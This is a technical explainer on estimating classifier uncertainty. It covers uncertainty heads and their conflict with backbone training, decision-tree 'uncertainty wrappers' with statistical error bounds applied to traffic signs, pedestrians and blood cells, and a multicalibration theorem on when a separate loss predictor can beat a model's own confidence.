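Ordinary classifiers don't neglect hard cases in this way. With log loss, the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit equals the total probability the network gives to the other classes, so the images it gets most wrong have the most influence on training. But adding an *uncertainty head*, a small output module that predicts the network's own error, can create a different conflict.

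Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, describes uncertainty estimation as a second task for the model and explains that a head can produce the estimate in the same pass as the answer, with little extra computation. Ensembles need several networks or several passes through one, and each adds computation.

The most direct version is *loss prediction*, in which the head predicts the classification loss for each image. With e(x) for the backbone's features, f(x) for the classifier's output and u for the head, the combined objective is

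L = L_task(y, f(x)) + [u(e(x)) − L_task(y, f(x))]².

Training treats the classification loss as a fixed number in the second term, so the network can reduce this term only by predicting the loss more accurately, not by making the loss easier to predict.

Suppose the two-sign classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.961. Its average log loss is then 0.07 on sharp images and 1.00 on low-resolution ones. If the backbone's features distinguish the two kinds of image, a good head will predict these two values, even though the classifier's confidence is the same for both. If they don't, the head's best prediction for every image is the overall average, 0.165.

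Both terms in the combined objective change the backbone. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) found that when they trained a classifier and an uncertainty head together on ImageNet, the two tasks interfered with each other and the shared features got worse. The existing implementation dealt with this by stopping training early, at about the twelfth pass through the data.

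The two tasks may conflict because classification benefits from similar features for all "stop" signs, sharp or blurred, while loss prediction benefits from features that distinguish sharp signs from blurred ones. The loss-prediction term can also produce much larger gradients. If an image has a loss of 5 and the head predicted 1, the gradient on the head's output has a size of 8, whereas the gradient of log loss on any logit never exceeds 1. A few badly misclassified images could therefore change the backbone a lot.

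Kirchhof and colleagues used the same repair as Stirn's group and blocked the head's gradients from the backbone. They also made three other changes:

- They no longer stopped training early.
- They froze the backbone and stored its features, which made training up to 180 times faster. For a large network, training the head took about two and a half hours instead of 18 days.
- They trained the head to rank images instead of predicting the exact loss. For each pair of images, the head has to give the one with the higher loss an uncertainty at least 0.1 higher. The result is a ranking, not a calibrated probability.

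The tests used photographs of birds, cars and products from classes that the network had not trained on. Recall@1, the share of images whose nearest neighbour in the backbone's features belongs to the same class, rose by 0.065 ± 0.012. A version of the AUROC, which measures how well the uncertainty estimates separate images with a correct nearest neighbour from the rest, rose by 0.021 ± 0.030. The ± margin is the distance from the median to the furthest of five training runs.

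Protecting the backbone improved retrieval without clearly changing the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The four changes were made together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Unlike the other backbone, the frozen one received no further training on ImageNet, which may explain some of the gain in retrieval.

### What a frozen backbone still contains

The frozen backbone makes it possible to test whether training for the answer removes signs of a poor input. It was trained only for classification, and the head receives only its features. If the head responds to blur, those features must contain some trace of blur.

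Kirchhof and colleagues degraded the bird, car and product photographs by blurring them, covering parts with grey boxes, zooming in strongly or adding random noise. Every kind of damage raised the predicted uncertainty, and more damage raised it further. Of these, only zooming had been part of the training.

So a backbone trained for classification can retain information about input quality that isn't needed to name the object. This is evidence against Kläs's second step, at least for large vision networks trained on log loss. The features may not encode blur itself, however. Blur may just make an object's features less distinctive, and the head may have learned that images with indistinct features tend to have a high loss. That could be just as useful for predicting errors.

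The test also does not check whether the uncertainty rose by the right amount. An estimate that increased only slightly on badly blurred images would pass, even if the error rate had risen sharply. A separate test on photographs of cats and dogs gives some idea of how useful the estimates are. When the system declined the most uncertain 10% of images in each class, the share of wrong retrievals fell from 22.8% to 19.6%. If all the declined images had been errors, it would have fallen to about 14%.

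Kirchhof and colleagues also compared the head with the *entropy* of the original classifier's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread over the classes. The head had the higher AUROC on 7 of 13 data sets and the entropy on the other 6. On the data set used for training, the head scored 0.791 and the entropy 0.798. The classifier's own probabilities therefore predicted errors about as well as the head did, which raises doubts about whether the head adds anything. Kirchhof and colleagues prefer the head for practical reasons, since the classifier's output layer has 17 million parameters in their standard network and other kinds of pretrained network may have no such layer.

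The head's uncertainty estimates reflect noise but not unfamiliarity. They tended to be higher for images on which human annotators disagreed (an AUROC of 0.701), but didn't distinguish training images from those in unseen data sets (0.503). Kirchhof and colleagues see this as an advantage for a head meant for new data sets, because otherwise every image in them would get a high uncertainty.

They also tried adding strong artificial damage to half of the head's training images. None of the kinds of damage they tried improved its AUROC on the unseen photographs, and some lowered it. They suggest that artificial damage doesn't resemble the uncertainty in real images. The result weakens the case for using artificial blur to make up for a shortage of naturally poor images, though the test photographs weren't chosen for poor quality.

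### Is the conflict inevitable?

A broader comparison suggests that the conflict is common but not inevitable. In *URL*, a benchmark for uncertainty estimates on unseen data sets, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) tested 22 combinations of eleven methods and two kinds of backbone. They trained each network on ImageNet under various settings, then measured Recall@1 and the quality of the uncertainty estimates on the same kinds of bird, car and product photographs.

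For each of the 22 combinations, they compared the settings that gave the best retrieval with those that gave the best uncertainty estimates. The two differed considerably in 14 combinations. In the worst case they mention, gaining 0.01 in AUROC meant losing 0.21 in Recall@1. In a second analysis, which covered all the settings rather than just the two best, they found a trade-off in 15 combinations.

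Adjusting the settings within most methods improved either AUROC or Recall@1 at the expense of the other, but an engineer could do well on both by choosing a suitable method. Loss prediction had the second-best average AUROC (0.568, against 0.569 for the best method) and the second-best average Recall@1 (0.53, against 0.57). The paper concludes that the existence of a general trade-off is "still up to debate".

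Loss prediction's good performance is also compatible with the gradient conflict that the later paper found. The benchmark team chose when to stop training by checking performance on separate data, which would have limited the damage to the backbone.

The uncertainty estimates in this comparison were weak, however. Even the best methods had an average AUROC below 0.57, while a network trained on the test classes themselves reached 0.68. The benchmark does not show whether much better estimates would also have been compatible with good retrieval.

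The study provides evidence that responding to image quality is useful. Networks that more often gave a cropped image a higher uncertainty than the original also tended to have better uncertainty estimates on unseen data sets, with a rank correlation of 0.54. By contrast, the quality of a network's uncertainty estimates on ImageNet was almost unrelated to their quality on those data sets (0.09).

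### Adding an estimator to a finished network

Engineers can avoid the conflict by attaching an estimator to a trained network without changing the network itself. In *CUPID*, Xu and Fan (2026) designed a module that fits between any two layers and produces two estimates, one meant to capture noise and the other unfamiliarity.

The module estimates noise by predicting a variance, using essentially the same loss as mean-and-variance regression. To estimate unfamiliarity, it learns to alter the network's internal features as much as possible without changing the output. The module then alters the features of each new image and passes them through the rest of the network. If the output changes a lot, the image gets a high unfamiliarity score. The module learned from familiar images which changes leave the output the same, so those changes should affect the output more for an unfamiliar image.

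Xu and Fan tested how well the module detected classification errors in two kinds of medical image. On eye scans for glaucoma, the noise estimate had the highest AUROC, 0.870 compared with 0.829 for the best competing method. On photographs of skin lesions, the unfamiliarity estimate was best, at 0.855 compared with 0.846. The noise estimate reached only 0.769 on these photographs, so an engineer would need labelled test data to know which of the two estimates to trust.

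The module's noise estimate did worse than chance at telling familiar eye scans from those in another collection, PAPILA, which have lower contrast and a reddish tint. Its AUROC was 0.379, and it usually gave the PAPILA scans a lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. The unfamiliarity estimate had an AUROC of 0.877 on the same task. An engineer who expected the noise estimate to flag visibly different image quality would have been misled, although it isn't meant to detect unfamiliar images, and its low uncertainty wouldn't be wrong if the network classified the PAPILA scans accurately.

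Neither estimate could harm the classifier, but training the two together had mixed effects on the estimates. On PAPILA, joint training raised the unfamiliarity estimate's AUROC from 0.771 to 0.877 but lowered the noise estimate's from 0.508 to 0.379. Both estimates became slightly better at detecting errors on the familiar eye scans.

Xu and Fan also placed the module at three depths in the classifier, and the noise estimate improved as the module moved closer to the output. We would expect the opposite if the network gradually removed signs of noise from one layer to the next. The noise estimate was also better near the output in a network that sharpens low-resolution images. These results fit those of Jimenez and Katzfuss, whose ordinary networks recognised ambiguous digits better than the versions that read an earlier layer.

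The main comparison in *CUPID* leaves out the classifier's own softmax confidence. That score might have matched the module on error detection, since the classifier's entropy did about as well as the uncertainty head in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*.

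## Can a separate estimator supply what the model left out?

Kläs's other remedy is to use separate models for the answer and the uncertainty, and he cites a method from the study of rivers. A separate estimator can measure the original image, so it isn't limited to the information left in the network's features.

### A second model for a river's flow

Solomatine and Shrestha (2009), in *A novel method to estimate model uncertainty using machine learning techniques*, started with a conventional model that predicts the daily flow of the Bagmati River in Nepal from rainfall and evaporation. Once they had tuned this model, they left it alone and trained a second one to predict its errors:

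1. They sorted past days into five overlapping groups by rainfall, river flow and the size of the model's error. One group held mostly low flows, for example, and another held the flood peaks.
2. For each group, they found the range that contained the middle 90% of the errors.
3. They trained a *model tree*, which is a decision tree with a small linear formula in each final group, to predict the two ends of that range from the rainfall and flow of the current and previous day.

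Adding the range to the predicted flow gives a 90% prediction interval. Nobody knows the current day's flow in advance, so the second model uses the first model's prediction of it.

Solomatine and Shrestha chose the inputs of the second model separately because they considered the two models very different. The river model needs evaporation to predict the flow. But evaporation didn't help as a separate variable for sorting days by error, so they used it only by subtracting it from the rainfall.

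They compared the intervals with those of three other methods on two and a half years of later data.

| Method | Flows inside the 90% interval | Average width (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | 88.1% | 165 |
| Meta-Gaussian | 90.0% | 226 |
| Quantile regression | 86.1% | 217 |
| GLUE | 63.9% | 120 |

The second model came close to 90%, and its intervals were much narrower than those from the meta-Gaussian method, which transforms the errors to fit a bell curve, or from quantile regression, which fits straight lines to the ends of the range. The comparison with GLUE isn't fair, because GLUE covers only the uncertainty in the river model's parameters.

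Some local errors don't show up in the overall figure. The upper limits were too high when the river was low, and the interval missed the highest peak of the 1995 monsoon. Solomatine and Shrestha warn that the method is reliable only for conditions like those in its training data, which seldom include extreme floods.

The study is evidence that a second model can describe the river model's errors well. It doesn't show that the river model lost anything in training, because hydrologists had designed that model's structure by hand.

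### How an uncertainty wrapper works

Kläs and Lena Sembach adapted the idea to classifiers in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, with traffic signs as their example. An *uncertainty wrapper* treats the classifier as a closed box and estimates its chance of error from the conditions in which it is working. Engineers build one in seven steps:

1. They list *quality factors*, meaning conditions that could make a sign harder to recognise, such as rain, darkness, motion blur or a dirty lens.
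2. They find a way to measure each factor. A rain sensor can do this, and so can a small network that detects rain in the image.
3. They run the classifier on labelled images and record whether each answer was right.
4. They grow a decision tree that predicts from the quality factors whether the answer will be right. Each final group, or *leaf*, collects images with a similar chance of error.
5. They sort a fresh set of images into the leaves and count the errors in each. These images have to be representative of the conditions in which the car will drive.
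6. They turn each count into an upper bound on the leaf's error rate, at a confidence level they choose.
7. They add the chance that the car is outside the setting for which they built the classifier.

Using different data to build the tree and to set the error rates helps with rare conditions. Engineers can include extra images of rain and fog when they build the tree, so that there are enough examples to find useful splits. They can then set the error rates using images in which rain and fog are as common as on real roads.

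Pruning this tree by error rate could remove a split on resolution, as in the earlier example, because both branches would usually predict "right". The wrapper's builders avoided this in a later traffic-sign study by choosing splits with the *Gini index*. For a leaf with error rate u, the index is 2u(1 − u), which is twice the expected Brier score, a proper scoring rule. They then merged only leaves that held too few images.

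### Calculating the bound

Suppose a leaf contains 1,000 of the fresh images and the classifier got all of them right. The true error rate in that leaf probably isn't zero. If it is u, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 independent cases is (1 − u)^1000. The upper bound at 99.9% confidence is the value of u at which this chance falls to 0.1%:

(1 − u)^1000 = 0.001, so u = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0069.

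The wrapper would report an uncertainty of at most 0.69%. With 200 images and no errors, the bound would be 3.4%. If there are errors, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing that many or fewer. The 99.9% means that if engineers repeated the procedure with new samples, the bound for a given leaf would be too low at most once in 1,000 times.

In the two-quality example, 10,000 fresh images would include about 9,000 sharp ones with 90 errors and 1,000 low-resolution ones with 300 errors. The bounds at 99.9% confidence are about 1.4% and 35%, compared with true error rates of 1% and 30%. Using these bounds as uncertainty estimates gives a Brier score of 0.0301, close to the 0.0299 of a classifier that uses the exact error rates and well below the 0.0375 of one that does not account for quality.

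With only 1,000 images, the bounds rise to about 2.5% and 46%, and the Brier score rises to 0.033. The wrapper still does better than assigning every image the same confidence, but its estimates for low-resolution signs are much too pessimistic. Its builders accept this because they want estimates that are rarely too optimistic.

### Adding the chance of being out of scope

The last step covers use outside the intended setting. A second component compares measurements such as the GPS position with that setting. Fraunhofer IESE has also described an algorithm that uses a representative set of traffic-sign images to estimate the chance that the model is being used out of scope.

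Engineers can't collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended setting, so *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* makes the worst-case assumption that answers there are never correct. If the leaf's bound is 0.69% and the chance of being out of scope is 2%, the total uncertainty is

1 − (1 − 0.0069) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7%. The chance of being out of scope can therefore easily outweigh the quality estimate.

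### Is the wrapper better than the model's own confidence?

If training removes information about quality, a wrapper that measures quality should give better estimates than the network. Jöckel and Kläs tested this in *Could We Relieve AI/ML Models of the Responsibility of Providing Dependable Uncertainty Estimates?* (2021) by comparing wrappers with in-model estimates, including those of deep ensembles. The wrapper's Brier score was slightly worse.

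This counts against a strong reading of Kläs's 2018 argument. In the two-quality example, a network that retained no information about quality would have a Brier score about a quarter higher than a wrapper with plenty of data. A network that scores slightly better than the wrapper must therefore have good information about its own errors.

However, the result doesn't prove that the network's confidence accounted for quality. That confidence can also reflect the content of the image, such as a sticker on the sign or a "3" that resembles an "8", whereas a wrapper that measures only weather and blur gives the same estimate for all signs in the same conditions. The network's confidence could therefore account for quality less well than the wrapper does and still score better. The wrapper's estimates are also slightly less accurate because it reports upper bounds, although this loss nearly disappears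 with enough data.

Gerber and colleagues report that Jöckel and Kläs found wrappers especially useful under the difficult conditions in the comparison, such as a shortage of training data. The wrapper also has advantages that the Brier score doesn't measure. An engineer can read the tree and check whether it makes sense, and the bounds come with a stated statistical confidence.

Engineers can use both together. Jöckel and Kläs also considered giving the wrapper the network's own confidence score as an additional factor, so that the tree can split on rain, on the score or on both. If the network gives sharp and blurred signs the same score, the tree has to split on blur to separate them. If the score already separates them, measuring blur adds nothing. In both cases the wrapper turns the result into a bound.

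This makes the wrapper somewhat less simple. An engineer can check an explanation for high uncertainty such as "heavy rain and a dirty lens", but "heavy rain and a score below 0.93" is only a partial explanation.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023) compares the wrapper with conformal prediction, another method that works outside the model. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a blurred speed limit sign, the set might be "30" and "80". A wrapper suits systems that need a single answer and its chance of error.

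### Smoother estimates for pedestrian detection

A decision tree's uncertainty estimates jump suddenly from one group to the next. In one example from Gerber and colleagues, the tree assigns an uncertainty of 16% to a pedestrian 11.450 metres away and 43% to one 11.451 metres away. The jump is statistically legitimate because each figure describes its group correctly, but nobody would expect a difference of one millimetre to change the uncertainty that much.

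They tested five smoother alternatives. A *random forest* is a form of bagging with decision trees. A *fuzzy tree* sends an image down several branches at once, with weights. For example, an image might belong half to a leaf with an uncertainty of 38% and a quarter each to leaves with 8% and 24%. Its uncertainty is then

0.5 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.27.

A *soft tree* does the same with smooth curves for the weights. The other two alternatives average several fuzzy or several soft trees.

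The team drove a simulated car through a town and ran YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on images of people crossing the road up to 25 metres away. They varied the weather evenly in the data used to grow the trees. For the two datasets used to set and test the error rates, each with about 400,000 cases, they matched the weather to ten years of German records. The bounds used a confidence level of 99.99%.

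| Estimator | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.119 |
| Single tree | 0.122 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 |
| Several fuzzy trees | 0.138 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 |
| Several soft trees | 0.163 |

The detector was wrong in about 28% of cases, so giving every answer that average uncertainty would have scored 0.203. The single tree cut this score by 40% by using factors like distance and weather. Smoothing usually made the estimates worse.

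Gerber and colleagues prefer the single tree to the random forest in many cases, because the forest's calibration error was 0.113 and the tree's was 0.0007. That comparison may be misleading, because a smooth estimator gives almost every image its own value. If testers group images by identical estimates, most groups contain one image, whose observed error rate can only be 0% or 100%. The calibration error then equals the whole Brier score, which is almost exactly what the study reports for the soft trees. The total Brier score doesn't depend on this grouping, and the forest's is slightly better.

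The simulator also simplified the wrapper's task by supplying exact values for factors such as the distance to each pedestrian. A real car can't measure the distance to a pedestrian its detector has missed, unless another sensor has found them.

### Several images of the same sign

A car approaching a sign takes many pictures of it, and combining a network's answers for those pictures can reduce errors. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* studies how to estimate the uncertainty of the combined answer. The team used 1,307 series of photographs of German signs and added nine kinds of simulated defect, including rain, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. The test series were ten images long, and the combined answer was whichever sign the network had named most often so far.

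Voting lowered the average error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%, and by the tenth image it was 3.7%. Errors on single images also became rarer as the sign grew larger in the picture, which fits Kläs's example of resolution.

Combining the uncertainties is harder. If two images each have a 10% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But dirt on the lens affects every image in the series, so the errors tend to occur together. The team compared three simple rules with a *time-aware wrapper*, whose tree also uses four facts about the series so far:

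- the share of earlier answers that agree with the combined one
- the number of images
- the number of different answers
- the total certainty of the answers that agree

In the table, overconfidence is the part of the calibration error that comes from underestimating the error rate.

| Answer | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
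| Vote | Original wrapper, latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Vote | Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Vote | Highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Time-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates made them far too optimistic, as the lens example suggests. Taking the highest estimate made them so pessimistic that a constant average would have done better, with a score of 0.0526. The time-aware wrapper was clearly the best, and could guarantee an uncertainty of at most 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, for 66% of the cases.

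The first row of the table gives less support to the idea that a wrapper can supply information about quality that networks lack. Always predicting the average would give a Brier score of 0.0726 for single images, and the original wrapper improved on that by only 9%. The much larger gain of the time-aware wrapper came from the network's own answers. The share of agreeing answers alone reduced the score from 0.0498 to 0.0370. Adding the total certainty lowered it to 0.0356, and the other two facts then contributed nothing. A network whose answers change from one image to the next is probably unreliable on those images, whatever the weather.

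Memorisation may explain part of the weak result for single images. The team grew the wrapper's tree on images that the network also appears to have trained on. If the network had memorised some of them, it would have made fewer errors on them, leaving the tree less data for learning the effect of rain. The fresh data would correct the error rate in each leaf, but couldn't add a split that the tree had missed.

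### Blood cells

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* applies the method to blood samples from 100 healthy donors. A machine passes stained cells through laser beams one at a time and records how brightly they glow. Small neural networks identify four types of cell from these brightness values. Each network classifies a cell from that cell's values alone, but the wrapper could also use the rest of the sample, such as how many other cells had similar values and whether the network had given them the same label.

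These extra factors helped only with cell types that the networks identified less accurately. For natural killer cells, one such type, the best wrapper lowered the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043. For B cells and T cells, which the networks identified more accurately, the brightness values alone worked just as well. One set of factors, based on each cell's rank within its sample, made the estimates for natural killer cells worse. Choosing factors therefore takes some trial and error as well as knowledge of the field.

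Doctors mostly need the share of each cell type in a sample, so the team converted the uncertainty estimates for single cells into a range for that share. Suppose a network labels 1,000 cells as natural killer cells, with an uncertainty of 2% each, and 9,000 as something else, with 0.5% each. The lower limit is 1,000 × 0.98 = 980 natural killer cells, and the upper limit is 1,000 + 9,000 × 0.005 = 1,045. The ranges were usually wider for samples on which the network had made more mistakes, and they commonly included the true share.

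When the team looked into one wide range, they found an error in the human labels rather than in the network's answers. A wrapper learns from those labels, so the "chance of error" it estimates is the chance that the network's answer disagrees with them.

These three studies test which kind of wrapper works best, but none compares the wrapper with the confidence of the network it surrounds. They therefore can't show whether the networks had lost the information that the wrappers used. In the blood study, much of the improvement came from information about other cells, which the networks never had.

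### What the guarantee covers

In one blood sample, the range was too narrow and missed the true share. The team suspects this happened because cells from the same donor aren't independent. The wrapper's error rates came from 2.3 million cells but only 33 donors.

The traffic-sign series have the same weakness, because the formula for the bound treats every image as separate evidence, although the ten images in a series show the same sign in much the same weather. In the extreme case where the network is either right on all ten or wrong on all ten, 1,000 images amount to only 100 independent cases, and the bound for a leaf with no errors would be 6.7% instead of 0.69%. Counting series instead of images would be safer but would require far more data.

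Data also run short when conditions are rare. The traffic-sign study required at least 200 images in every leaf. If fog, dusk and a dirty lens occur together in one image out of 10,000, engineers need about two million representative images to give that combination its own leaf. Otherwise, it has to share a leaf with easier conditions, and the bound will be too low for the images where a warning matters most.

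A tree with more leaves is also more likely to have at least one bound that is too low. At 99.9% confidence, each leaf's bound has up to a 0.1% chance of being too low. A tree with eight levels of splits can have 256 leaves, and if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 23%.

The wrapper still works well when the mix of measured conditions changes. Suppose low-resolution images rise from 10% to 20% of the total. The classifier's overall accuracy falls from 96.1% to 93.2%, so a constant confidence of 0.961 is now too high. The error rates for sharp and low-resolution images haven't changed, so the wrapper's estimates remain correct. But the wrapper can't adjust for conditions the engineers didn't measure. If low sun causes errors and the wrapper has no measurement of glare, its estimates will be too optimistic in a sunnier region.

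Even a correct bound applies to a leaf as a whole. Suppose the error rate in a leaf is 0.5%, below its bound of 0.69%. The classifier might make no errors on nine in ten of the leaf's images and misread the signs in the rest 5% of the time. The wrapper gives all of them the same 0.69%, which is about seven times too low for the difficult signs. More data would tighten the leaf's bound but wouldn't separate the two kinds of sign. The tree needs another factor to tell them apart, and the classifier's own confidence may be the easiest one to get.

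## When can any estimator beat the model's own confidence?

Uncertainty heads and wrappers sometimes improve on a network's own confidence and sometimes only match it. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that explains when an improvement is possible. The theorem applies to models that give a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a sign is a stop sign or whether an answer is right.

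Any such model already implies an estimate of its own loss. If it gives the outcome a probability p, and p is correct, its expected loss is

H(p) = p × ℓ(1, p) + (1 − p) × ℓ(0, p),

where ℓ(1, p) is the loss if the outcome occurs and ℓ(0, p) the loss if it doesn't. For squared loss, which is the Brier score of a single answer, this works out to p(1 − p). A probability of 0.9 therefore implies an expected loss of 0.09, and nobody has to train anything to get that number.

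A separate *loss predictor* is useful only if it is more accurate than H(p). Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three kinds by the information they receive:

- A *prediction-only* loss predictor receives p and nothing else.
- An *input-aware* one also receives the input, such as the image.
- A *representation-aware* one also receives a further description of the input. The description can be internal, such as the features in one of the model's own layers, or external, such as the output of a different network or a reading from another sensor.

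An uncertainty head uses an internal representation, which contains only information from the image, while an external representation can contain information that isn't in the image.

The *advantage* of a loss predictor is the mean squared error of H(p) as a forecast of the actual loss, minus the mean squared error of the loss predictor.

### Finding a group where the model is wrong

Proper scoring rules have a property that makes the theorem easier to understand. With y equal to 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not, the actual loss is

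ℓ(y, p) = H(p) + H′(p) × (y − p),

where H′ is the derivative of H. For squared loss, H′(p) = 1 − 2p. The error in the model's own estimate is therefore y − p multiplied by a number that depends only on p. To predict that error, a loss predictor has to identify inputs on which the outcome occurs more often, or less often, than the model's probabilities imply. In other words, it has to find a group of inputs on which the model is miscalibrated.

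*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, means that a model is calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) illustrates the need for it with a medical model that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall calibration error much. Likewise, an image model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on low-resolution images if they are rare.

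To measure departures from multicalibration, Gollakota and colleagues use functions c that give every input a weight between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error for a set C of such functions is

MCE = the largest value of |E[(y − p) × c]| for any c in C.

If c is 1 for low-resolution images and 0 for all others, the quantity inside the bars is the average error of the model's probabilities on low-resolution images, multiplied by their share of the total. For a set F of loss predictors, the theorem is

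½ × (largest advantage in F) ≤ MCE ≤ √(largest advantage in F′).

Each loss predictor f in F defines one weight function, c = (f − H(p)) × H′(p). The set F′ is slightly larger than F because it also contains mixtures of each f with H(p).

The left side means that any loss predictor with a large advantage reveals a group on which the model's probabilities are wrong, and the right side means that any such group can be turned into a loss predictor with an advantage. So an estimator can beat the model's own estimate only if the model is miscalibrated on some group the estimator can identify, and the size of the miscalibration limits the gain.

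### The two-quality example

Consider again the classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.961. Let y be 1 if the answer is right. The classifier's own estimate of its squared loss is 0.961 × 0.039 = 0.037 on every image. The actual loss is 0.0015 for a right answer and 0.924 for a wrong one, so the true averages are

sharp: 0.99 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.924 = 0.011

low-resolution: 0.70 × 0.0015 + 0.30 × 0.924 = 0.278.

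A loss predictor that receives image quality can forecast these two values. Its advantage is

0.9 × (0.037 − 0.011)² + 0.1 × (0.278 − 0.037)² = 0.0064,

which is about a fifth of the squared error of the classifier's own estimate. The multicalibration error for this loss predictor is also 0.0064. The theorem's limits are 0.0032 and 0.080, a factor of 25 apart, so it is much better at establishing whether a gain exists than at predicting its size.

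A prediction-only loss predictor gains nothing here, because it receives a confidence of 0.961 every time, which is correct on average. It would gain if the classifier were miscalibrated overall. For example, if the classifier's confidence were 0.99 on every image, its estimate of its loss would be 0.0099, while the true average would be 0.038. Correcting that difference would give an advantage of 0.0008.

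A loss predictor can gain less from a rare group. If only 1% of the images had low resolution, the advantage of a loss predictor that receives image quality as an input would drop from 0.0064 to 0.0008, although the classifier's confidence would be even further off on the low-resolution images.

### Better probabilities, same answers

The theorem is compatible with Kläs's argument, in which some information helps the uncertainty estimate without helping the answer. The theorem implies that a successful loss predictor always exposes a flaw in the model, but that flaw is in the model's probabilities.

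Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that if you can find a group on which a model is miscalibrated, you can lower the model's squared loss by adjusting its confidence on that group. In the example, raising the confidence to 0.99 on sharp images and lowering it to 0.70 on the others improves the Brier score from 0.0375 to 0.0299. Both values are above ½, so the classifier's answers don't change and its accuracy remains 96.1%.

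When a separate estimator beats a model's confidence, the model's probabilities could be better, but its accuracy may already be as high as possible. Correcting a probability changes the model's answer only if it moves the probability across ½, as it did for some low-resolution images in the earlier version where 80% of the signs were "stop" signs.

Similarly, a model can support good decisions and still give poor estimates of its own losses. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) considers models whose predictions lead to a loss as low as that of any rival in a benchmark set, for every loss function in a large family. It shows that such models don't have to be calibrated, either overall or within groups. One reason is that moving some of a model's probabilities closer to the truth can only lower its loss, even if the resulting mix of probabilities is no longer calibrated. A stricter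 condition does require a form of calibration across groups. Roughly, the condition is that losses are the same on average with real labels as with labels drawn from the model's own probabilities.

### A blind spot

If the model's probability p is exactly ½, the squared loss is 0.25 whether or not the outcome occurs. The model's own estimate of that loss is also 0.25, so it is correct even when the probability is wrong. For example, if the sign classifier gave its answers on low-resolution images a confidence of 0.50, that confidence would be 20 percentage points too low, but no loss predictor could improve on the classifier's estimate of its squared loss.

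In the theorem, this blind spot appears as H′(½) = 0, which makes the weight function zero. The same problem occurs, less severely, at probabilities near ½. Failing to beat a model's own estimate therefore doesn't prove that the model is calibrated in every group.

The probability at which the blind spot occurs depends on the loss function, and it can shift if the loss penalises one kind of mistake more heavily. Gollakota and colleagues also prove a version of their result for many loss functions at once. If a model passes a wide enough set of multicalibration tests, no loss predictor in F has more than a small advantage for any of those losses. Users who weigh mistakes differently could then all rely on the same probabilities instead of each training a loss predictor.

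### Tests on bank data

To test the theorem, Gollakota and colleagues used two public data sets, one on credit defaults and one on bank marketing. They trained six types of model, including decision trees, logistic regression and small neural networks. For each model, they then trained four types of input-aware loss predictor to predict its squared loss. They used features such as occupation, education and gender to define 13 subgroups in one data set and 15 in the other. The multicalibration error was the largest calibration error in any subgroup.

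Loss predictors beat a model's own confidence by more when the model had a higher multicalibration error. This held for every combination of model type and loss predictor type tested. Naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees were poorly calibrated overall, and the advantage of loss predictors over them was larger in the subgroups with the worst calibration. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were well calibrated overall, and loss predictors had almost no advantage over them in any subgroup.

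These results agree with the theorem but don't test the case in the two-quality example, where a model is calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated in one group. The models that left room for improvement were miscalibrated overall, so a prediction-only loss predictor might have achieved much of the same gain. The groups were also mostly demographic and unrelated to input quality.

The theorem suggests that a fairer test of an uncertainty wrapper would give it the network's confidence as well as the quality factors, because every loss predictor in the theorem receives the model's probability along with any other information. Jöckel and Kläs instead compared the wrappers' estimates with the networks' own, and found that the wrappers scored slightly worse. If a wrapper with both inputs still can't improve on the network's confidence alone, that is good evidence that the network already accounts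 for the quality factors, at least away from the blind spot.

### What the model never received

An estimator with other information can beat a model's confidence even when the model is calibrated on every group identifiable from its input. Suppose the sign classifier gives low-resolution images a confidence of 0.70, and nothing in the images reveals the weather. Half of them come from rainy days, when the classifier is right 60% of the time, and half from dry days, when it is right 80% of the time.

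No input-aware loss predictor can beat this classifier's own confidence, and further training on the same images can't improve it. But an outside estimator with a rain sensor can replace the confidence of 0.70 with 0.60 or 0.80, which lowers the Brier score from 0.0299 to 0.0289 without changing the classifier's answers.

Engineers could remove this advantage by giving the sensor's readings to the classifier, but they would then need a reading for every training image. An outside estimator needs readings only for the labelled images used to fit it, which may be far fewer. Engineers can also add an outside estimator to a classifier that they bought and can't retrain.

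Gollakota and colleagues cite several earlier studies that used external information. One group used skin type to assess facial recognition systems, and another combined experts' opinions with a model's predictions about medical tests. The advantage of having extra information depends on how much of it the model could already infer from its input. For example, a camera image usually reveals heavy rain, in which case a rain sensor adds little.

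### The gap to ideal abstention

A system that can abstain needs confidence scores that rank its correct answers above its wrong ones. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy a but answers every input it would get right before any it would get wrong. At coverage c, the ideal classifier's accuracy on the inputs it answers is 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c otherwise.

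At 90% coverage, the ideal version of the two-sign classifier is right on all of its answers. The version with constant confidence is right on 96.1%, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. The version that accounts for image quality is right on 99%, a gap of 1 point.

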